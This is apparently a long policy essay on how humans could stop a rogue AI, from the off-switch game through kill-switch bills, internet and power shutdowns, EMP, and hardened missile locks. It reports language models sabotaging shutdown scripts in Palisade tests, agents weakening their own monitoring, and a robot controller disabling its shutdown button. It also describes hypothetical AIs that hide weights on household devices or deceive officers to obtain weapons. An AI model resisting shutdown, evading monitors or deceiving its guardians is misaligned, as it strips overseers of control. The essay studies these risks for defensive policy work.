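| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99.9% confident would ignore an overseer who is wrong once in 400 decisions, which is better than most people manage on hard questions. This may be harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. But a robot that is 99% sure and right only 80% of the time would also override people, and it would do worse than if it had listened to a reasonably good overseer. Overconfidence may therefore lead an AI to reject an off switch when it most needs one.

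A superintelligence would know more than its overseers about most things, so its confidence might be justified. It could still be uncertain about what people value, and designers hope to preserve that uncertainty. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error in the AI's beliefs about human preferences could remove its reason to defer to people. He concluded that designers should not rely on this reason alone.

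The game also assumes that the robot wants what the human wants. Suppose instead that an AI values finishing its own project at +10, whatever people think of it, and expects them to stop it 20% of the time. Acting is then worth 10 to the AI, and deferring is worth 8. Better overseers would not help, because the AI doesn't care about the harm they are trying to prevent. The off-switch game therefore gives no reason to expect a rogue AI like this to cooperate.

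### What models did when they faced a shutdown

In July 2025, Palisade Research described experiments testing how language models behave when a shutdown would interrupt their work. A model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer, and partway through it received a warning that the computer would shut down. The model could see and change the short program that carried out the shutdown, so it could accept the shutdown or prevent it.

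OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction. With 100 runs per experiment, a model that never resisted in testing could still resist up to about 3% of the time.

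Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its task. Palisade Research therefore reworded them to tell models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. Some models also resisted more often when the instruction came from the developer rather than the user, although OpenAI trains its models to follow developers over users.

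That month, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini once the prompt said clearly that complying with the shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to survive. Such confusion probably explains much of the behaviour, but it doesn't fit well with the resistance Palisade still saw under its clearest wording.

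The evidence for a survival drive is mixed. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested when the prompt warned that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would "never run again". But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction. Many models said they had disabled the shutdown to finish the task, and one said it was following instructions to override the shutdown, although its instructions said the opposite. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

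In September 2025, a longer paper by the same team also found resistance in GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported sabotage in up to 97% of runs in some settings. In early 2026, Palisade let a language model control a robot dog with a physical shutdown button. In some runs, the model changed the robot's program so that the button had no effect. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which shows that models may also interfere with safeguards outside such tests.

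In July 2025, Palisade thought such models posed no significant threat because they could not carry out long plans. Leading agents now complete long programming and research jobs, so that reassurance is out of date. But the tests measure whether a model removes an obstacle it can easily edit, and none of these models had to defeat a switch on a separate machine. For the person trying to stop the model, it hardly matters whether it was confused or wanted to survive, because the switch failed either way. It matters more to developers, who might fix confusion with clearer instructions but would have to use training to change a survival drive.

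Developers have begun to include accepting shutdown in their rules for models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight over their other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

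These rules avoid the weakness of the off-switch game by requiring a model to accept shutdown even if it is confident the overseer is wrong. They work only if training makes the model follow them. If a model resisted in one session in 10,000 and ran a million sessions a day, it would resist 100 times a day. So developers also need switches that work on a model that has ignored the rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

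On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to make such switches compulsory. No current law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

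The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product built on one. It must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

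Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the model or moving essential work to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

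- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- the AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

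The incident must already have happened, so suspicion would not be enough. But only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or damage, so the department could act early if it learned that a model had hidden something from its monitors. The last kind is very broad and, read literally, could include a coding agent that cheats to pass a test its user has set. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

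A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no fixed deadline for the shutdown itself. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This process suits an emergency because the AI would be off during the dispute.

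The reporting deadline is much less suitable, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California, New York and the EU all allow far less time for serious cases. If a rogue AI's copies doubled daily, they could multiply about 33,000-fold in 15 days.

Breaking the ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15% of daily revenue, and it might pay for a few days while it argued that its model was safe. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which might be harder to treat as a business expense.

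### Where the bill would and would not work

The bill might not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. A company that offered no AI to outsiders would be exempt, however powerful its models were. A company like OpenAI would be covered because of its public products, but the text is ambiguous about its unreleased models. The bill's duties concern the technology "of such covered entity", which could include any sufficiently expensive model the company has, but the company's lawyers could argue that the definition refers only to technology it offers to others. This ambiguity is serious because the main attacker in July was an unreleased model.

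The bill's exclusion for structured testing also means that the Hugging Face attack, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill, might not count as an incident, because it began during an internal test. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

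The bill needs some exclusion. Without one, each of o3's 79 sabotaged runs could have counted as an incident if it had met the bill's other conditions, and companies might stop running such tests. Congress could solve the problem by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill would do little to stop copies running elsewhere. An order goes to the company responsible for the model, which can stop its own copies but not one on a stolen server abroad. The bill also would not normally apply to a small firm that had downloaded an open-weight model. The department could consider the release of weights when it updated the definitions, but a new definition would not identify the machines running the model. The duty to preserve the weights would help investigators, but it would also leave a stored copy that somebody would have to guard.

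The bill would therefore be most useful while the AI still ran on known hardware and its developer was slow or unwilling to act. This case is important because the developer may lose a great deal of money by stopping. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies able to shut down their agents will deploy them faster and in "higher-stakes markets". He sees this as an advantage, and it may be one for those companies. But if hospitals and power companies trusted AI more because it had an off switch, they would depend on it more, and using the switch would do more harm.

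Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Congress had not done so by early December. If it does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The British proposal to shut down data centres

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of particular AI systems inside it. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

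The amendment covers some practical details that the American bill leaves out. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Ministers would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If an operator broke the rules, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

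The Commons debated the amendment along with many others on 16 June 2026. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The UK government rejected a call for a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). This is true in that a British order would not stop a model that served British users from a data centre in the United States. An order could also disrupt public services in Britain. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an official estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, so closing their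 British data centres could take down public services along with the AI.

But the amendment would have let ministers stop one system in one building, not all AI. That is possible and might sometimes be enough. The government gave a good reason not to rely on such a power, but it is a much weaker reason not to have it.

Onwurah also cited the American restrictions on Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign decision could derail the British government's digital plans. Britain could lose an AI it depended on if Washington ordered a shutdown, yet be unable to order one itself. ITPro reports the argument that Britain needs both a kill switch and less reliance on foreign technology.

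The government has since sought narrower powers. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was already "exploring" targeted measures on national security risks in early September. On 19 October, it proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

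On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised to pass the cyber security bill, which would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not mention a shutdown power. Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give directions in the interests of national security, and a minister might try to use this power to close a data centre in an emergency. But without the equipment, secure channels and exercises in Sobel's amendment, the operator might receive the order over a network the AI had already entered, and have no practised way to carry it out.

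## Shutting down networks and power on a global scale

Closing a data centre in Britain would not affect copies of an AI in Brazil or Japan. Once an AI has spread to many countries, people could search for its copies machine by machine, or shut down something every copy needs, such as the internet or electricity. A shutdown would not require them to know where the copies are, but it would also cut off everyone else who depends on the same cables and power lines.

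In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that this could mean attacks on power grids, water systems and financial institutions. In October, Anthropic published a research post, described in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thought they might get computing power from cheap internet-connected devices and might be able to replicate without help by the end of 2026. It warned that "there's no centralized point to shut off".

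Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. He is probably right about the immediate danger, since a model that fits on a cheap TV is far from a superintelligence. But a weak AI on a million TVs could still be very hard to remove.

Barnett and colleagues think an AI confined to data centres would be fairly easy to shut down, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The most detailed study of the extreme options is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It covers measures that the United States might carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight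 the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off an electromagnetic pulse that reaches the ground over a huge area. The pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, roughly

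voltage = field strength × length of the conductor.

The pulse's peak field is about 50,000 volts per metre, so one centimetre of exposed wire could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic components. A larger bomb would hardly raise the peak. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment on long cables is at greater risk. A slower part of the pulse can also drive damaging currents through power lines.

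Joshua Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* recalls one well-known precedent. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, about 300 street lights failed and burglar alarms went off, but most electrical equipment kept working. The pulse's field there was well below its peak, and few devices of the time contained microchips, so the test is a poor guide to what a stronger pulse would do today.

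Buildings weaken the pulse. According to Vermeer, metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the same centimetre of wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry weaken it less. Large data centres often have few windows and a lot of metal, so the chips inside might survive a pulse that disabled the phones and pumps in the town outside. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon.

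The number of explosions is another problem. To produce the peak field on the ground, a weapon must generally explode less than 100 kilometres up. It would then affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

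15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take 50 to 100 explosions. Neighbouring explosions would also have to be separated in time, because each one ionises the air that the next pulse depends on. Nobody knows how long the gap must be, and an AI could use it to prepare.

Fewer explosions would be enough if people aimed only at known data centres. But if they knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

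Other nuclear powers would see missiles coming and might take them for a first strike. A warning from Washington might persuade them to wait, if they believed it and if the AI hadn't cut communications or forged other messages. Even without retaliation, the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than the people fighting it. An AI with shielded robots and stored copies might recover first. Vermeer doubts that all these conditions could hold at once, and it is hard to think of a case where they would.

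### Switching off the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own operator. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcements on to other networks. If a network withdraws its announcements, the others no longer have a route to it. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to go offline. They withdrew nearly all the country's routes within about an hour, and most stayed down for five days.

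Vermeer considers doing the same worldwide. If the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, which form the backbone of the internet, all withdrew their routes at once, nearly all of it would become unreachable. But no official list of these providers exists, and most are probably outside the United States. Smaller networks might also treat the withdrawals as a fault and automatically reverse them. A newer security system, in which networks check signatures on each other's route announcements, offers a shortcut because it depends on only five regional registries. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of network operators who had joined a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested it.

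The domain name system is easier for the US government to reach. It translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down the root servers would not stop the internet at once, because many networks keep copies of its records, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

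An AI might get around both measures. It could store numerical addresses instead of relying on names, which exist mainly for people's convenience. It might also set up new routes through machines it already controlled. Attacking the name system therefore looks like a particularly poor option, since it would cut off ordinary users and barely affect a capable AI.

The remaining option is to disconnect the equipment. Networks pass traffic to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, and there are more than 1,500 of these, according to the Internet Society. Undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Thousands of people would have to unplug cables at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still work.

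People might not need to disconnect everything, however. A few internet exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia, carry a very large share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. That may be too optimistic, because big technology companies send much of their data over private cables that bypass the exchanges.

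A slower internet would hinder some of the AI's activities much more than others. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models come to about 1,000 gigabytes. If the disruption cut a connection from one gigabit to ten megabits a second, transfer times would change as follows.

| What the AI sends | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-gigabyte model | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
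| A 119-gigabyte model | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| A page of plain text | Almost no time | Almost no time |

Large models would spread about a hundred times more slowly over such a connection, which would give people time to remove copies before they multiplied. Existing copies could still agree on a plan, because a plan takes up very little data. A slowdown would do most harm to an AI that had split one model across thousands of household devices, because the devices would have to exchange data constantly to run it.

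Barnett and colleagues suggest gentler ways to slow the AI's spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could verify their customers' identities, and governments could ask the public not to help the AI. The identity checks would work best before a crisis, while the AI was still looking for its first accounts.

Vermeer is so pessimistic about an internet shutdown partly because the analysis covers what the United States could do alone. Egypt needed no foreign permission to shut down its own networks. If 50 governments did the same within an hour, they would achieve far more than Washington could by trying to control providers abroad, although they would need a plan and a way to agree on when to act. But none of these measures would delete any copies of the superintelligence, and people would then have to find those copies without using the internet.

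### AI that hunts or crowds out the rogue

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the AI. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their processing power on useless calculations. The goal would be to leave the rogue AI too little processing power to run, so the software wouldn't need to recognise it.

The vermin might work quite well against a large model. If a copy of the model needs the memory of 16 chips and the vermin fill two of them, the copy must move, shrink or slow down drastically. But hospitals and banks that use the same machines would also lose computing power. The AI could also delete the vermin on any machine it fully controlled. To survive, the vermin would have to change faster than the AI could find them, and software that does this is also hard for its makers to control. A built-in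 kill switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the AI might find it and use it first.

The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds copies of the rogue and removes them. It could have a big advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue ran on stolen chips. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter needs the freedom to break into machines and adapt to a clever opponent. Restrictions that keep it obedient might make it too slow to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI, with better hardware than the first.

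A program released to hunt down a rogue superintelligence could itself disrupt networks, as a much simpler program did in 2003. That August, somebody released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was supposed to delete itself in 2004. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. This happened even though Welchia had no goals of its own and did roughly what its maker intended. A hunter program would also have to enter computers in countries that had not agreed to it, and their governments might think they were under attack.

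The order of these measures also matters. Vermeer's example of a layered defence starts with AI tools that hunt the rogue, followed by an internet shutdown, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would rather use the hunters after the networks and data centres are down, because hunters cannot cut off the rogue's resources quickly. His order seems safer, since the rogue could not escape while the hunters worked. But the hunters couldn't travel over the closed networks either, so people would have to carry them from site to site on drives.

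### Cutting power one region at a time

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local power cuts but mentions that authorities might choose them over a nuclear pulse. People already know how to cut power locally, which is a practical advantage over the global options. Grid operators switch off whole districts in turn when electricity runs short, and each country can do this on its own territory.

A regional power cut would still hurt people before it stopped the AI. Someone who needs a breathing machine at home may be in danger within hours, while a data centre can run for a day or more on diesel generators. Some large AI data centres also make their own electricity from natural gas, so officials would have to shut off the gas too.

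Disconnecting only the data centres would avoid most of this harm. The largest have their own substations, and a 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use at least 75 megawatts to have equipment for disconnecting them in a grid emergency. Officials could use the same equipment against a rogue AI if they also stopped the sites' own generators. They would need to black out the whole region only if the AI was running on small groups of chips in offices and homes that they could not identify. Even then, a building with solar panels and batteries could still have power.

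Power cuts are also easier to start than to end. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, for reasons unrelated to AI. Engineers restored almost all of it by the next morning, helped by electricity from France and Morocco. If those countries had lost power too, engineers would have had to restart the grid using only the few power stations that can start without outside electricity.

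### How many people a long blackout would kill

Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down power could affect billions of people, but he doesn't estimate how many would die. Past blackouts give a rough idea. The last column of the table shows deaths per person per day without power.

| Blackout | People affected | Time without power | Deaths | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
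| New York City, August 2003 | 8 million | About 1 day | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, February 2021 | About 20 million | 42 hours on average | 246 | 7 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 3.3 million | About 84 days on average | 2,975 | 11 |

The New York figure comes from Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, who compared deaths during the blackout with the usual number. The Texas figure is the state's official count, and other estimates are more than twice as high. Researchers at George Washington University estimated the deaths in Puerto Rico in the months after Hurricane Maria.

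These rates are surprisingly similar, given how different the causes were. New York was hot, many Texans died of cold, and the hurricane had also wrecked roads and homes. Some of the agreement is probably luck, but about ten deaths per million people per day seems a reasonable starting point. Roughly 7.5 billion people have electricity, so a worldwide blackout would kill about

7,500 × 10 = 75,000 people a day,

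or half a million in a week. About 170,000 people die on an ordinary day.

This figure is probably much too low for a long blackout. Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and drinking water from outside, but in a worldwide blackout there would be no unaffected region to send them. Water pumps and petrol stations need electricity, and food deliveries need petrol. Once hospitals had used up their diesel and towns their stored water, deaths could rise quickly, though nobody knows how quickly. The often-repeated claim that 90% of Americans would die within a year became widely known after a congressman, who had read it in a novel, raised it at a hearing in 2008.

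Losing only the internet would kill fewer people at first than losing power. In July 2022, a failed update took down the network of the Canadian company Rogers for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, some could not call an ambulance, and debit card payments failed across the country. People still had light, heat and water. After a week without networks, though, shops might be unable to order food, so the effects would become more like those of losing power.

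A shutdown would kill fewer people if officials knew which buildings held suitable chips. Suppose a region of 10 million people has 100 such buildings, and 20 teams each need two days to search one. The search would take ten days. On these figures, cutting power to the whole region for that long would kill about 1,000 people, whereas disconnecting only the 100 buildings might kill very few.

Officials would also have to consider whether the shutdown would work. If a blackout would kill 1 million people and an AI might kill 1 billion, a shutdown that was certain to work would be justified by a 0.1% chance that the danger was real. If the shutdown had only a 10% chance of working, that threshold would rise to 1%. These low thresholds are uncomfortable because officials who followed them would usually kill a million people without saving anyone.

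### Containment, removal and reconnection

Gruetzemacher sorts countermeasures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Typical measures | Damage to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the AI, closing one data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Closing groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots | Serious, possibly worldwide |
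| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic |

He recommends using a class of measures only when the AI threatens to do at least about as much damage as they would. By the estimate above, a week-long global blackout would be justified only if the AI threatened to cause well over half a million deaths. A nuclear pulse would also belong in Class 2, because it would destroy much of the power supply. Disconnecting data centres at their own substations would stay in Class 1, which is a strong reason to try it first. But Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the machines the AI is using. If it is running on household devices, they might have to choose between measures that are too weak and a blackout.

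In all three classes, containment comes before neutralisation, and people should reconnect only after both. Reconnecting too early may leave them worse off than before the shutdown, because the AI could have learned from its failed attempt. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides its weights across many ordinary devices and leaves a small program to restart it when people appear, from news reports, to be relaxing their precautions.

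A very thorough search would still miss some copies. Suppose there are 625, and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss about six on average, and their chance of finding all of them would be 0.2%. They would need a 99.99% chance of finding each copy to have a 94% chance of finding them all. If one copy survived and the number of copies doubled daily after reconnection, there would be more than 625 again in ten days.

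That calculation assumes the copies find the same weaknesses as before. People could use the shutdown to patch machines, change passwords and wipe suspicious servers, so that a surviving copy had nowhere to spread. They could also reconnect one region at a time, waiting a few weeks before the next. If the AI reappeared, they would have to shut down only that region again, though a copy might stay hidden until the last region was back. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" for checks before they resume normal work.

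Judging by the death rates in past blackouts, power should probably be restored before networks. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI might stay contained if networks remained off while electricity returned. Hospitals and water pumps could then run while people searched for copies of the AI, although those copies would have power too. To be almost certain of removing the AI, people could replace all network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks they would do this only after a disaster that nearly ended civilisation.

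Governments would also have to trust each other. Barnett argues that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. A thousand-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive, and states would be tempted to keep a captured superintelligence. They could power down their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries check, but they would lose everything else the chips did, and the inspectors still couldn't search everywhere a drive might be hidden.

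### How far each measure could reach

None of these global measures is needed while the AI runs only on known hardware, because its operators can switch that hardware off. The table gives a judgement for the three later stages.

| Measure | Spread over networks | Commanding armed force | Sustaining itself without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting data centres | Good, if people know which ones | Only if troops can reach the power lines | Poor, as the AI has its own power |
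| Regional blackout | Fair, at a high human cost | Fair, if people still control the grid | Poor |
| Cutting exchanges and cables | Slows copying but removes nothing | May weaken the AI's coordination, and the army's too | Poor |
| Attacking the domain name system | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Hunter AI | Unknown, possibly good | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nuclear pulse | Poor, and far too destructive | Might disable unshielded drones | Possible, if the AI's machines are unshielded |

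Most of the useful options apply when the AI has spread but controls no weapons. At that stage, people mainly lack a list of where the chips are and an agreement on who may order them shut down.

A blackout would backfire against an AI that sustains itself without people, because it would weaken only the human side. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse might still damage the AI's factories and power lines, and people would have the least to lose by using one at that stage. But shielding against such a pulse is well established, with published military standards, and an AI that built its own machines could shield them from the start.

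## Hardening weapons, infrastructure and institutions in advance

People would have few good options once an AI commanded weapons or could supply itself without human help. It would be better to keep any AI from reaching that point than to have to defeat one that had. People can start now, while they still control the weapons, pumps and power stations, without knowing whether any particular AI is dangerous.

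Gruetzemacher suggests listing every way a loss of control could become irreversible, then blocking the easiest ones first. The list would need many experts and constant revision, and it is unclear which organisation could manage that.

### Defences that do not depend on outsmarting the AI

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want engineers to treat a superintelligence as an attacker with particular abilities and limits, not as all-powerful. They start with "primitives", building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics, such as a random key. Protocols set out how the blocks work together, and practices keep the system usable for the people who run it. A threat model describes what the attacker can do.

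A sound cryptographic method is not enough by itself. The one-time pad is mathematically unbreakable if nobody uses a key twice, but in early 1942 Soviet printers duplicated thousands of key pages, which later allowed American codebreakers to read all or part of nearly 3,000 secret messages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a very intelligent AI would probably succeed in a similar way, by making a defender's assumptions false rather than by breaking mathematical limits.

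Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore hope to "deny, delay, and expose" the attacker, but they don't promise a perfect defence. They would close the routes that are certain to work, leaving the attacker with routes that may fail or that somebody may notice.

### A missile that needs a code

Suppose an army has 10,000 missiles, and each has a lock with its own random 12-digit code. After three wrong tries, the lock disables the missile. Officers keep the codes on paper in safes. An AI that tried to guess would have a chance of

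10,000 × 3 ÷ 10^12 = 3 in 100 million

of unlocking even one missile. Intelligence would not improve these odds, because random digits have no pattern to find. The AI would have to try something else.

| Route | What the AI would need | What could stop or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lock | A person or robot with tools at each missile | Guards, and locks that disable the missile if anyone opens them |
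| Tamper with the lock before delivery | Access to the design or the factory | Tests of randomly chosen locks on separate equipment |
| Steal the codes | Somebody who can open the safe | Safes that take two people to open |
| Deceive the officers | A convincing false order | A call to headquarters on a separate line |
| Provoke a real war | Two governments willing to fight | Codes that expire after a day |
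| Use other weapons | Weapons without locks | Locks on the most destructive weapons first |

Deception needs the least equipment. Suppose each attempt to deceive an officer has a 10% chance of success, and officers report half of the failed attempts. After a report, the army changes every code. The AI's chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is then

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If the AI has to deceive two officers who check the order separately, each attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding, and its overall chance falls to about 2%. The army can also give each pair of officers the codes for only 20 missiles, so that one success gives the AI 20 instead of 10,000.

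The 10% may be far too low. Starting in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played informal games in which he acted as a confined AI and tried to persuade another person to release it. He won three of the five games he has described. If an AI deceived each officer 60% of the time, it would have a 53% chance against two officers and about 14% against five. The games are weak evidence about officers guarding missiles, because the players knew that nothing real was at stake and Yudkowsky never published the conversations, but they suggest that two people may not be enough.

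A real war would be the hardest route to block, because the officers would enter the codes willingly. Codes that expired after a day would at least lock the missiles again once people realised what had happened.

Locks of this kind have existed since the 1960s, when the United States began fitting them to nuclear weapons. Armies have good reason not to put them on every weapon, because a unit that lost contact with its code holders couldn't defend itself. American missile submarines went without them for decades for much the same reason. A simpler safeguard is the safety pin that ground crews already pull from many bombs and missiles before a flight. A drone that needs a person to pull a pin cannot take off armed on an AI's order alone, though a deceived or frightened person could still pull it.

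### What compulsory delays can do

Locks and approvals also slow an AI down. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate by how much. An agent has to make a series of discoveries by testing ideas, most of which lead nowhere. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a useful idea is

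β + (1 − β) × r,

where r is the share of ideas that are useful. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, their chances are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligent agent advances nearly five times as fast. Its lead can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times.

In a digital setting, where tests are quick, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When Luuk made ten steps wait for authorisation, the lead fell to 2.8 times, because the waiting added the same delay to both agents. For example, if a job takes one agent 90 days and another 10, adding 30 days of compulsory waiting makes it 120 days against 40. This cuts the faster agent's lead from ninefold to threefold.

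The ninefold limit comes from the values Luuk chose, so it is weak evidence about real AI. The simulation also leaves out what people fear most, which is an agent bypassing an approval. The delay would probably still be useful with real AI, because people would have those 30 days to notice what the agent is doing.

Luuk concedes that the method is weakest for money transfers, cloud accounts and other things that exist only on computers, where an AI that got past the controls could act before anyone responded. The remedy is to put "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval for important actions.

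Banks have some experience of stopping false orders. In February 2016, thieves sent 35 false payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, totaling nearly $1 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York held back 30 of them, and another bank queried a spelling mistake in one of the other five. The thieves still got away with $81 million, and a superintelligence would presumably avoid such mistakes.

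### Running power, water and communications by hand

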